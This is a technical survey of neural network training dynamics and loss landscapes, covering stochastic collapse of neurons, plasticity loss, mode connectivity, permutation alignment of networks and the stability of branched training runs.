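Suppose a reflection Q of the parameters leaves the loss on every training example unchanged. In the one-parameter example, Q changes the sign of θ. Differentiating L(Qθ) = L(θ) gives Q∇L(Qθ) = ∇L(θ). On the mirror, the set of points where Qθ = θ, this becomes Q∇L(θ) = ∇L(θ), so the gradient lies along the mirror and a gradient step from the mirror stays on it. Since this holds for every example, it holds for every batch, whatever the learning rate.

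Swapping two neurons in the same layer is such a reflection. Its mirror is the set of parameter settings where the two neurons have identical incoming and outgoing weights, which makes them cloned units.

The second reflection changes the sign of all the weights into and out of one neuron. With tanh as the activation function, the two changes cancel, since (−v)·tanh(−wx) = v·tanh(wx). The mirror is the set where all of these weights are zero, so the neuron has vanished from the network. Activation functions such as ReLU lack this exact symmetry, but the set is still invariant as long as the function is zero at zero. The gradient for the outgoing weight contains the neuron's output, which is zero, and the gradient for the incoming weights contains the outgoing weight, which is zero too. (If the neuron has a bias, it must also be zero.)

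A fully connected network with 10 hidden layers of 100 neurons has 1,000 sets where one neuron has vanished and 49,500 where two neurons in the same layer are identical. Gradient flow leaves many of the saddles on these sets after a delay, but SGD may never leave a set if the noise is strong enough to make it attracting.

For a single neuron, v·σ(wx), Chen and colleagues work out when this happens. They use label noise, which means adding fresh random errors to the training labels at every step, because it is easier to analyse than batch noise. Let ζ² now stand for the learning rate times the variance of those errors. The vanished state attracts if

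σ′(0) · ζ²/2 > |Σxy| / Σx²

The right-hand side is the slope of the best-fit line through the origin, and it measures how strong the signal is. In the simulations, the labels were roughly equal to the inputs, so a single neuron could fit them well, but the neuron still vanished once the noise exceeded the predicted level.

For identical neurons, the paper has only a simulation of this kind, with two neurons and label noise. The neurons became identical during training, and more noise or a higher learning rate made this happen faster, up to a level beyond which the effect stopped.

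### Counting neurons in image classifiers

Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger networks by training two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with a smoother function, GELU, because ReLU has additional symmetries that would have made the results harder to interpret.

They first set aside vanished neurons, defined as those whose incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest in the layer. For each remaining pair, they put all the weights of each neuron into one vector, p or q, and computed a distance:

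2‖p − q‖² / (‖p‖² + ‖q‖²)

This distance is 0 for identical neurons and 2 for neurons whose weight vectors are at right angles, as unrelated ones nearly are in high dimensions. Chen and colleagues then grouped the neurons into clusters and counted each cluster as one independent neuron. They describe the cut-off both as a distance of 0.1 and as a difference of 10% of the neurons' norms. These are not the same because the distance is squared, so two equally large neurons at a distance of 0.1 differ by about 32% of their norm. Even so, two vectors with hundreds of entries would almost never come this close by chance.

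After training, some layers contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons, while others showed hardly any clustering. When Chen and colleagues sorted the neurons in the clustered layers by incoming weights alone, the outgoing weights fell into the same clusters, as expected if whole neurons had become copies of each other.

Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons after 100,000 steps. In VGG-16, the proportion of independent neurons dropped sharply where the layers double in width from 256 to 512 channels. In ResNet-18, it rose and fell from layer to layer. ResNet-18 has shortcut connections that add one layer's output to a later layer's. Two neurons joined to shortcuts stay identical only if their counterparts in the other layer are also identical, and Chen and colleagues think this stricter requirement explains the pattern.

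The results for batch size did not follow the theory. In the formula for D, halving the batch size has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, so smaller batches should leave fewer independent neurons. Instead, the number changed in complicated ways. Chen and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the sampling is the cause. In practice, each pass through the data uses every image once, and random alterations of the images add more noise.

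Weight decay may also explain part of the learning-rate result. All of these runs used it, and it shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, which pulls neurons towards zero even without noise. A higher learning rate makes the decay stronger. At a learning rate of 0.1 with the decay used here, a weight that gets no gradient from the data shrinks to less than 1% of its size in 100,000 steps, and momentum makes it shrink faster. Another experiment avoids part of this problem by keeping the learning rate fixed and randomly changing a share of the labels in each batch. More wrong labels left fewer independent neurons, but wrong labels also weaken the signal that counteracts the decay. A better control would be full-batch training with the same learning rate, decay and number of steps, which the paper does not include.

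### Why fewer neurons might generalise better

Practitioners have long known that keeping the learning rate high for some time after the loss stops falling, then lowering it, often improves a network's accuracy on new examples. Chen and colleagues propose that stochastic collapse explains this, and illustrate the idea with the two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues, adding label noise.

In that network, the strength s of each pattern grows towards its target a. If the two layers have equal weights w, then s = w², and w follows the double-well equation with its minima moved to ±√a. The collapse condition becomes a < ζ²/2, so the network never learns patterns weaker than this threshold. If the weak patterns are mostly accidents of the training sample and the strong ones are real, the network avoids overfitting.

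Lowering the learning rate lowers the threshold, so some of the suppressed patterns can begin to grow. How soon they matter depends on how close to zero they have come. For a pattern with a = 0.2 and a noise level of ζ² = 1, ln s changes near zero at a typical rate of 2a − ζ² = −0.6. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduces ζ² to 0.1 and raises this rate to +0.3. Time in these equations is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so undoing one step at the high learning rate takes about 20 steps at the low one. A long first phase at the high learning rate can therefore keep a weak pattern out of the network until training ends, even though its suppressed state is no longer an attractor.

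Chen and colleagues simulated this with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, eight real patterns, and random errors in the training data. Runs with more label noise did better on new data after the learning rate fell. In a second version with ordinary batches and no label noise, smaller batches did better. The analysis makes strong assumptions, including that the initial weights and the noise both line up with the patterns, and that the noise has a separate random source for each pattern.

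They then trained the image classifiers at a learning rate of 0.1 and continued from checkpoints at 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 steps at a rate of 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had already levelled off by the first checkpoint, but the number of independent neurons fell during this plateau. The later the learning rate was lowered, the fewer independent neurons the network had at that point and the higher its final accuracy.

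The two trends fit the proposed explanation, but they could also be separate effects of training longer at a high rate. One could test this by making two copies of the network just before the drop, nudging the cloned units apart in one of them, and checking whether the gain in accuracy disappears. Weight decay is again a possible alternative explanation, because in the linear model, noise reduces the long-run average of s from a to a − ζ²/2, and weight decay of strength ζ²/2 would give the same value without noise.

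### Two neurons and a change of task

Because D is proportional to η, stochastic collapse at a maximum or saddle goes away if the learning rate is small enough. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way for SGD to get stuck, which can happen at any small learning rate if the network has first trained for long enough on something else.

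Their network has two ReLU neurons without biases:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x)

Each input is a random point on a disk of radius 2. In the first task, the correct output is the point's horizontal coordinate if positive and zero otherwise, so one neuron is enough. In the second task, the correct output is the point's distance from the centre, and the best solution has two neurons pointing in opposite directions. Two neurons that point the same way cannot get the loss on this task below 0.59. A network counts as recovered when its loss reaches 0.4, which it can do only by separating the neurons.

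All weights decay at a rate λ of 0.05. During the first task, this makes the angle δ between the neurons shrink roughly as e^(−λT), where T is the number of steps times the learning rate. During the second task, gradient flow makes the angle grow at a rate of 2/π − λ, or about 0.587. Gradient flow therefore needs about (0.05/0.587)T, or 0.085T, plus a constant, to undo a first task of duration T.

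Each SGD step uses only a few inputs, and very few inputs can separate the neurons. A ReLU neuron is on if w·x is positive and off otherwise. An input changes both neurons by the same linear rule when both are on, and changes neither when both are off. On average, such inputs together with weight decay shrink the gap between the neurons at the rate λ. Only inputs that turn one neuron on and leave the other off, which Zhao and colleagues call gate disagreements, move the neurons apart. These inputs lie in two thin wedges of the disk, with a total probability of δ/π.

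Each disagreement moves the neurons apart by an amount of order η/b, however small the angle already is. Disagreements occur with probability proportional to δ, so the average push is also proportional to δ, which causes the exponential growth under gradient flow. Under SGD, the push comes in rare jumps. If the angle is very small, a run may go a long time without a disagreement, and the angle keeps shrinking in the meantime, which makes the next disagreement less likely.

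The expected number of disagreements over the whole of the second task is therefore finite, however long the task lasts. At first there are bδ/π per step, and the number declines at the rate λη per step, so the total is

bδ/(πλη) = Γ/(πλ), with Γ = bδ/η

Zhao and colleagues call Γ the disagreement budget. At λ = 0.05, if the budget is below 0.157, the expected total number of disagreements in a run is less than one.

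In one run with T = 400, η = 0.001 and b = 16, the angle at the end of the first task was 1.67 × 10⁻⁸. The budget was about 0.00027 and the expected number of disagreements was about 0.0017, so the chance of meeting even one was roughly 1 in 600. From this checkpoint, full gradient descent recovered at time 34.4, close to the formula's prediction of 34. Four SGD runs stayed at a loss of about 0.6 while the angle kept shrinking at the rate of weight decay.

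Zhao and colleagues repeated this from 64 initialisations and followed each run on the second task up to time 200:

| Duration of first task, T | Runs that recover with SGD | Runs that recover with gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 100 | 64 | 64 |
| 200 | 59 | 64 |
| 300 | 20 | 64 |
| 400 | 7 | 64 |

The seven SGD runs that recovered at T = 400 had started with neurons in nearly opposite directions. In each run, one neuron had shrunk almost to nothing, so its direction had hardly changed and the angle between the neurons was still large.

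### Smaller steps, larger batches and added noise

Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a first task of fixed duration, SGD recovers as gradient flow predicts if the step size η is small enough. But they also prove that, at a fixed small step size, SGD very probably fails to recover for a time of order e^(c/η) if the first task lasts longer than a certain multiple of ln(1/η). They don't give a value for c or say how small η has to be, so the simulations, which ran to time 1,000 at most, cannot confirm the exponential. The simulations do confirm that the step size has only a weak effect on how long the first task can last before recovery fails. Cutting the step size from 0.004 to 0.00025 raised the duration at which half of the runs failed from 242 to 295, an increase of 53. The budget predicts an increase of ln(16)/0.05, or about 55.

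Increasing the batch size helps runs recover, but training for longer does not. In runs from constructed starting points with an angle of 10⁻⁴ and η = 0.01, increasing the batch size from 1 to 64 raised the recovery rate from 8% to 94%. In five settings where runs were followed to time 450, none recovered after about time 112.

Under SGD, neurons that point the same way thus have something like a basin of attraction, with an angular width of order η/b. Long training on the first task carries the network into this basin. Batch noise only makes the pushes that would separate the neurons too rare here, whereas in stochastic collapse it pulls neurons together.

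Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding a little random noise to the weights after every step of the second task. When each neuron got its own noise, recovery by time 1,000 rose from 4% to 23%, 89% and 100% as the noise increased. The same amounts of noise, applied identically to both neurons, gave only 4%, 5% and 10%. This comparison supports the proposed mechanism much better than the failures alone, because the two treatments differ only in whether the noise separates the neurons. It also shows why noise has such different effects in these models, since batch noise nearly vanishes in the gap between two near-clones and independent noise in the weights does not.

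The failure depends heavily on weight decay. Without weight decay in the first task, the angle would shrink only in proportion to 1/T and would still be far larger than 10⁻⁸ at a duration of 400. When Zhao and colleagues removed weight decay from the second task alone, runs kept recovering until the simulation ended. With decay rates of 0.01 and 0.05, the recovery rate levelled off at 29% and 4%, respectively.

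The proof also covers only about 1% of random initialisations, because it requires both output weights to start positive, the neurons to start on opposite sides of the direction that the first task rewards, and their combined size to be small. The 64 starting points in the experiments came from almost the same set. A wider network might be able to learn the second task with other neurons and leave the near-clones unchanged. Zhao and colleagues also leave open what happens with smooth activation functions, which have no sharp boundary between on and off.

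They also draw new inputs at every step, whereas most training reuses a fixed dataset. Reusing a dataset could make the problem worse, because if none of its examples fall inside the wedges, even full-batch gradient descent can't separate the neurons. With 50,000 examples, the wedges are likely to be empty once the angle is well below 0.00006.

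## Comparing finished networks: separate basins or one connected region

Theorists can often work out where training ends in the small models of the last two sections. Nobody can do this for a network with millions of parameters, so researchers train such a network several times from different random starts and compare the results. Most of these comparisons measure the loss at points between two finished networks in weight space to find out whether the networks share a low-loss region.

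### A curved path around the barrier

In 2018, two groups independently found that a curved path of low loss can connect two separately trained networks. The loss is usually high on the straight line between them, which on its own would suggest that each run ends in an isolated valley.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, kept two trained networks w₁ and w₂ fixed and trained a third set of weights, m, to bend the path between them:

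φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)m + t²w₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, φ(t) moves from one network to the other. At each step, they picked a random t, computed the gradient of the loss at φ(t) and adjusted m to lower the loss there. Repeating this lowers the average loss along the curve. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes. The table gives error rates on test images:

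| Network and data | Trained networks | Worst point on the straight line | Worst point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 67% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

The straight line between two good VGG-16 networks passes through a network that does no better than guessing, which with ten classes gives an error of 90%. A curve that avoids this network is only 1.55 times as long as the line.

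A path of constant accuracy would be weak evidence by itself, because some networks always have such a path between them. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation, shrinking the weights and biases in the right proportions scales down all the outputs without changing which is largest. One can therefore shrink the first network almost to zero and grow the second from there without losing accuracy, although the loss rises a lot on the way. On the trained curves, the loss stayed low too, and the networks along them made different predictions. Combining the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40% of the way along the curve reduced the error as much as combining those of both endpoints.

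Garipov and colleagues also plotted the loss on planes through parameter space. In the plane through three independently trained networks, each network sits in its own pit, surrounded by high loss. In the plane through two of them and the bend in the path between them, a low-loss channel connects the two networks. A plane shows only two of a huge number of directions, so minima that look isolated in one plane may be connected outside it. The choice of plane can also make a landscape look more connected than it is. The second plane, for example, contains a path that the researchers had trained to have low loss.

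The other group, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), used a method from chemistry in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones and adjusted each to lower its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain so that it could not slide towards either end. As they went, they respaced the networks and added new ones where the loss between neighbours was too high.

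Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each design. If low-loss paths lead from A to B and from B to C, joining them gives a path from A to C that rises no higher, so nine such paths can connect all ten networks. For one DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the training loss averaged 0.0008 at the trained networks and 0.0046 at the highest points of the paths, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. Draxler and colleagues conclude that the minima are probably points in a single connected low-loss region. Benton, Maddox and colleagues later found in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021) that such connections can be regions with several dimensions rather than single curves.

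These results make it hard to argue that every path out of a minimum leads to high loss. But as in the one-parameter example, whether two networks are connected depends on the loss threshold. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the highest loss along each path averaged 0.298, about seven times the 0.043 at the trained networks. An ordinary run first falls below 0.298 about halfway through training. The known paths do not connect the networks at the lower losses reached later in the run, but better paths may exist because the method finds only an upper limit on the barrier.

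### The same neurons in a different order

Two networks can have a barrier between them even if they compute the same function. For example, the network v₁σ(w₁x) + v₂σ(w₂x), which has two ReLU neurons, computes |x| when w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and both outgoing weights are 1. Swapping the neurons gives w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1 without changing the function. Halfway between the two versions, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every x.

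A curved path doesn't help here. To get from 1 to −1, w₁ has to pass through zero, and at that moment only one neuron is left to fit both sides of |x|, which it cannot do. A third neuron solves the problem:

1. Give the third neuron an outgoing weight of 0 and an incoming weight of 1, so that it responds exactly like the first.
2. Gradually transfer the first neuron's outgoing weight to the third. The output does not change, because the two neurons compute the same thing.
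3. The first neuron now has no effect, so change its incoming weight to −1. It responds exactly like the second, and can take over the second's outgoing weight in the same way.
4. Change the second neuron's incoming weight to 1 and transfer the third neuron's outgoing weight to it.

The two neurons have swapped places, and the loss has stayed at zero throughout. Each transfer moves along one of the lines of duplicated neurons that Fukumizu and Amari described. Draxler and colleagues give a similar construction for XOR, a problem that two hidden neurons can solve. The construction offers one reason why barriers were lower in their wider networks, which had more neurons to spare.

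The neurons in a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons can be ordered in about 10^3498 ways, and nothing steers independent runs toward the same order. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that this explains the barriers on straight lines between networks, and that suitably reordering the neurons of one network will probably remove the barrier between two networks trained by SGD. The formal version, which *REPAIR* (2022) restates, applies only to sufficiently wide networks. If the conjecture is true, the landscape still contains a vast number of separate basins, but they are reordered copies of one another, so the function a network learns doesn't depend on which copy a run reaches.

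*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a related result about curved paths in two-layer linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices. Such paths connect all zero-loss settings once reordering neurons is allowed. Without reordering, the settings form two groups, one in which the first matrix has a positive determinant and one in which it has a negative determinant. No zero-loss path connects the groups, because the determinant would have to pass through zero, where the matrix is no longer invertible. Swapping two neurons reverses the determinant's sign, which moves a network from one group to the other.

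### Finding the right order

Testing the conjecture on real networks requires a way to find the right order. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed three methods. The first pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same data. The second, weight matching, uses no data and looks for the order that brings the two networks' weights as close together as possible. Finding the best order for a deep network is computationally intractable, so the algorithm reorders one layer at a time, keeping the others fixed, until nothing changes. This takes seconds to a few minutes. The third method adjusts the order to reduce the loss at the midpoint between the networks. It gave the best results but needed far more computation.

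On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, weight matching left a smaller barrier in wider networks and none in very wide ones. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the barrier took layers 32 times their normal width. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

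Ainsworth and colleagues could not find a barrier-free matching early in training, so such matchings seem to become possible as networks learn. They also constructed low-loss networks that no reordering can connect by a straight line. The conjecture covers only networks that SGD finds, so these examples don't contradict it, but they show that the architecture alone can't guarantee the result. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports notable barriers between convolutional networks even after reordering, and suggests that SGD with a large learning rate finds solutions that differ by more than a reordering.

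Such failures don't settle whether the conjecture is true, because there are so many possible orders that the search may have missed a good one. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. Successes are therefore stronger evidence than failures, but so far they come mainly from wide networks on fairly easy data. Making networks wider may not steadily lower the barrier, either. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* shows that in two-layer ReLU networks, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and falls again as width increases, a pattern called "double descent".

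Matching networks in pairs is also limited evidence that all solutions lie in one basin. That would require each network to have a single ordering of its neurons that works with all the others at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that existing experiments support only the pairwise claim, in which a network may need a different ordering for each partner. In its own test with three networks, loss barriers shrank as width increased, so the stronger claim may hold for wide enough networks.

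### Transformers need more than reordering

Transformers can compute the same function with different weights in many more ways. An attention head compares inputs using the product of its query and key weights, so doubling one and halving the other leaves its output unchanged. Each layer also reads from and adds to a shared vector, the residual stream. With a suitable form of normalisation, rotating this vector and adjusting every layer's weights to compensate leaves the network's function unchanged.

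Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used these symmetries to align small six-layer transformers. After an initial weight matching, they trained the transformations themselves to reduce the loss near the midpoint between two networks. The barriers, measured on test data, were:

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2-style, book text |
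|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching by responses | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, residual stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Reordering removed most of the barrier between the vision networks, but only rotation brought it to zero. The remaining barrier of 0.41 between the language models means that, at the worst point between them, the interpolated model typically gives the correct next token a probability about a third lower than the original two models do.

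Exact symmetries do not change what either network computes, so the alignment result shows that a low-loss line connects the first network to a version of the second, even though the alignment procedure trains on the same quantity it is meant to reduce. Rotations, unlike reorderings, are continuous. Gradually rotating a transformer's residual stream leaves the loss unchanged, so the transformer's minima are never isolated points, even where straight lines between rotated copies cross a barrier.

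Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, train a transformation for each of the two networks instead of fitting one network to the other. They report almost no barrier between language models with 160 million parameters, tested on Wikipedia text. For a large vision transformer, ImageNet accuracy stayed above 69% along the whole line between the two networks. Small barriers remained between language models with billions of parameters.

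### What a missing barrier means

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes that researchers widely take the absence of a barrier between two networks to mean that they are in the same basin. For very wide networks, there may be another explanation. Ito and colleagues found that widening networks makes a barrier-free line more likely even without reordering. They attribute this to each layer of the merged network producing approximately a weighted sum of the two original networks' outputs at that layer, with weights that change exponentially with depth. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes the two original networks' computations as running almost independently inside the merged network.

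If so, the midpoint has low loss because it has enough capacity to contain both networks, much as one can combine the predictions of two separate models. The two networks may have learned quite different things. A low-loss line between wide networks would then be stronger evidence that they have spare capacity than that training found the same solution twice.

Normalisation can create a barrier between two networks that has little to do with what they have learned. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activity using stored averages, and the averages stored for two separate networks may not suit a mixture of them. Theus and colleagues note that the first zero-barrier ResNets used a different kind of normalisation, and that later work extended the result to batch normalisation by recalculating the averages.

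### Networks that solve a task differently

The clearest evidence for distinct regions comes from language classifiers. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained models on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). On each task, the models fell into clusters. Loss stayed low along the straight line between models in the same cluster, but large barriers separated them from models outside the cluster.

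The clusters also generalised differently on specially written test sets. On unfamiliar MNLI-style examples, models in one cluster behaved as though word order did not matter, so they could easily classify "the lawyer thanked the doctor" as following from "the doctor thanked the lawyer". Models in another cluster relied on shortcuts based on sentence structure.

Neuron order probably doesn't explain these barriers, because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights whose neurons are already in the same order. The barriers also match differences in behaviour, which suggests that the clusters are more than an accident of the parameterisation. However, the barriers are only on straight lines, and the 2018 results give good reason to suspect that curved paths connect the clusters.

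In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that two networks use dissimilar mechanisms if they are not linearly connected. They count mechanisms as similar if the same changes to the input leave both networks' predictions unaffected. For example, a network that recognises cows by their shape and one that relies on grass use dissimilar mechanisms, because changing the background affects only the second network's predictions. The claim can hold only after accounting for symmetries, since the two versions of |x| above compute the same function but have a barrier between them.

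Also, although a barrier is a sign of different mechanisms, the absence of one does not prove that the mechanisms are the same. Lubana and colleagues use their analysis to show that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a network relying on a misleading cue, and they propose a connectivity-based fine-tuning method that deliberately changes the mechanism. Their result is relevant to how hard it is to leave a state, because it shows that a network can adapt to new data and still keep the old cue. But a failure to remove the cue does not by itself show that training is attracted to it, since the new data may provide little training signal against using it.

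### Whether training moves along the path

As the two-factor model showed, training need not follow a low-loss path between two networks. In one experiment, Garipov and colleagues continued training networks from late in an ordinary run, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate in cycles of two or four epochs (passes through the data). They saved a checkpoint each time the rate reached its lowest value. The checkpoints' predictions differed enough to be worth combining, and the loss stayed low on the straight lines between successive checkpoints. A network that appears to have settled can therefore move some distance within a low-loss region if the learning rate increases. The experiment doesn't show whether such a network could reach the endpoint of an independent run.

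### Measuring size

Studies of "basin size" measure quite different things, which makes it hard to tell how large the regions are. Bosman and colleagues use "basin" for a stretch where a downhill walk stalls. They sampled the landscapes of small networks with walks that take steps of random size, and measured the number and average length of these stretches. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, they found stronger gradients and fewer points of zero gradient than with squared error. They also found fewer local minima in networks with more parameters.

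These counts are useful for comparing loss functions, but they do not show how many starting points lead to a given minimum. Bosman and colleagues also plot the loss against the size of the gradient at each sampled point. Two distant minima with the same loss look identical in such a plot, so it does not show how many separate minima there are.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) takes another approach and estimates how likely one would be to obtain a trained network by drawing parameters at random instead of training. This probability is a measure of volume, which can differ greatly from the size of a basin of attraction. In the one-parameter example from the first section, if θ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, it has about a 5% chance of landing in the right-hand region with loss below 0.01, but a 50% chance of being a starting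 point from which gradient flow ends at +1.

Estimating the second kind of probability for real networks requires training them many times. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2020) trains between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, each from random weights until it classifies every training example correctly. The experimenters record each network's predictions on a test set and count how often each set of predictions occurs. They use these counts to test whether SGD reaches a function about as often as one would find it by drawing random networks and keeping only those that fit the training data. The paper concludes that it almost does.

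If that is right, volume predicts fairly well how often training reaches a function, at least in networks small enough to train so many times. We learn less about individual basins, because the count groups together all networks with the same test predictions. These include reordered copies of a network and networks in unconnected regions that happen to agree on the test set.

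## Branching a training run: when the outcome is decided

Researchers branch a training run to find when it becomes settled which low-loss region the run will end in. They copy a checkpoint partway through training, train the copies separately and compare the results. Two networks trained from different random weights usually have a loss barrier on the straight line between them, while two copies of one network made at the last step of training have none, so the outcome is settled at some point in between.

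### How the experiment works

1. Train a network for k steps and save a checkpoint.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Introduce a difference. Either give the copies different batches from then on, or slightly change the weights of one copy and give both the same batches.
4. Train both copies to the end.
5. Measure the barrier between the two finished networks.

Repeating this for different values of k shows when the difference stops mattering.

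In the one-parameter example from the first section, with loss (θ² − 1)²/4 and a step size of 0.1, a run that starts at θ = 0.001 ends at +1, but subtracting 0.002 at the start sends it to −1. Twenty steps later, θ is about 0.0067, and the same subtraction no longer changes the outcome. Once θ reaches 0.5, changing the outcome requires subtracting more than 0.5. It is therefore normal for sensitivity to small changes to fade early in a run that starts near the border between two basins and moves away from it.

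Branching comes closer to measuring a basin of attraction than comparing independent networks does, because it tests where training goes from nearby points. However, it usually identifies a whole low-loss region as the outcome, not a single setting of the weights.

### When image classifiers become stable

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained the copies with different batch orders and different random alterations of the images. They measured the barrier in classification error instead of loss, as the highest error among 30 points along the line between two copies minus the average error of the two ends. They counted a network as stable if this barrier averaged below 2% over nine combinations of initial weights and batch orders.

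At initialisation, only LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, was stable. For all the others, error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had started from identical weights. Every network became stable later, at the points shown here for test error:

| Network and data | Full network stable from | Share of training | Pruned network stable from |
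|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | the start | 0% | the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | step 500 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | epoch 5 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | epoch 6 |

On training error, ResNet-50 became stable later than this, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point tested.

Copies made later in training have less time to drift apart, which could by itself explain why the barriers between them are lower. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps, regardless of the step k at which they made the copies, and restarted the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. The barriers hardly changed, so the lower barriers are due to the state of the network at step k rather than the shorter remaining training time.

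The last column of the table comes from an experiment on pruning. Frankle and colleagues trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the others to their values at step k and trained again. When ResNet-20 kept 16.8% of its weights and these were reset to step 0, it lost 3.2 percentage points of accuracy, and copies of it had a barrier between them after training. When the weights were reset to about step 500, the pruned network became stable and matched the accuracy of the full one. The two changes also coincided in the other large networks. Except for LeNet, randomly pruned networks never became stable at these levels of pruning, so stability depends on which weights remain as well as on how long they have trained. The experiment doesn't show that stability causes the higher accuracy, since both could result from something the network learns in those first steps.

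Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues repeated the branching experiment with ResNet-20 in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020). The barrier fell close to zero when they made the copies after two to five epochs. This fits the earlier result, since 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10 are about five epochs. The barrier also fell at a constant learning rate, so the later learning rate drops in the usual schedule are not responsible.

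Fort and colleagues also tracked the network's tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the output for another. The kernel changed quickly while the barriers were high, then slowly and steadily. To measure what the network had learned by a given epoch, they replaced it with its linear approximation around the current weights and trained that instead. Linear versions taken after three or four epochs made at most a third as many errors as one taken at initialisation, but they matched the full network only when taken after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs. Training therefore settles on a region well before the network finishes learning useful features.

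Fort and colleagues found that copies made after the barrier had disappeared still disagreed on some test images, though on fewer than networks in different regions did. The later they made the copies, the more closely the predictions agreed.

### Changing a single weight

When the copies see different batches until the end of training, thousands of small differences add up. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) introduced a single difference in *The Butterfly Effect*. Both copies got the same batches and the same image alterations, on hardware set to compute deterministically, and they stayed identical when neither was perturbed. The researchers changed one copy's weights once, either along the gradient of a randomly chosen batch or in a random direction, and reported the size of the change relative to the network's initial weights.

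For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change of 0.01% at initialisation produced large barriers, as did changing a single weight by much less than the rounding differences of ordinary hardware. When Kwok and colleagues made the same small changes after 125 steps (0.5% of training), during the 500-step learning-rate warm-up, the barriers were much lower. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10% had any effect. Stability therefore keeps increasing long after the network has become stable to ordinary batch noise.

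Kwok and colleagues also repeated the original design on their own network. Training on different batches from step k onwards produced barriers at least as high as those from a single perturbation the size of one step's batch noise. This helps explain why a single change becomes nearly harmless so much earlier in training than continuing noise does.

Reordering the neurons by weight matching did not lower the barriers between the copies. It usually lowers barriers between independently trained networks at least a little, so neuron order is unlikely to explain the barriers here. The copies' internal representations also differed more when the barriers were higher.

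A longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network both made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers from changes at initialisation. The paper's main text reports that larger batches make training more stable and weight decay makes it less stable, but an appendix reports the opposite for both.

Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the copies followed almost the same curve whatever the size of the initial change, possibly because the copies separate very quickly at first and more slowly after that. They did not find the exponential growth in distance that would occur if small deviations grew at a constant rate, as they do near the hump in the one-parameter example.

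### Starting from a pretrained network

Pretraining made image classifiers much more stable. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and perturbed it near the start of fine-tuning:

| Size of the change | Distance between final weights | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 |

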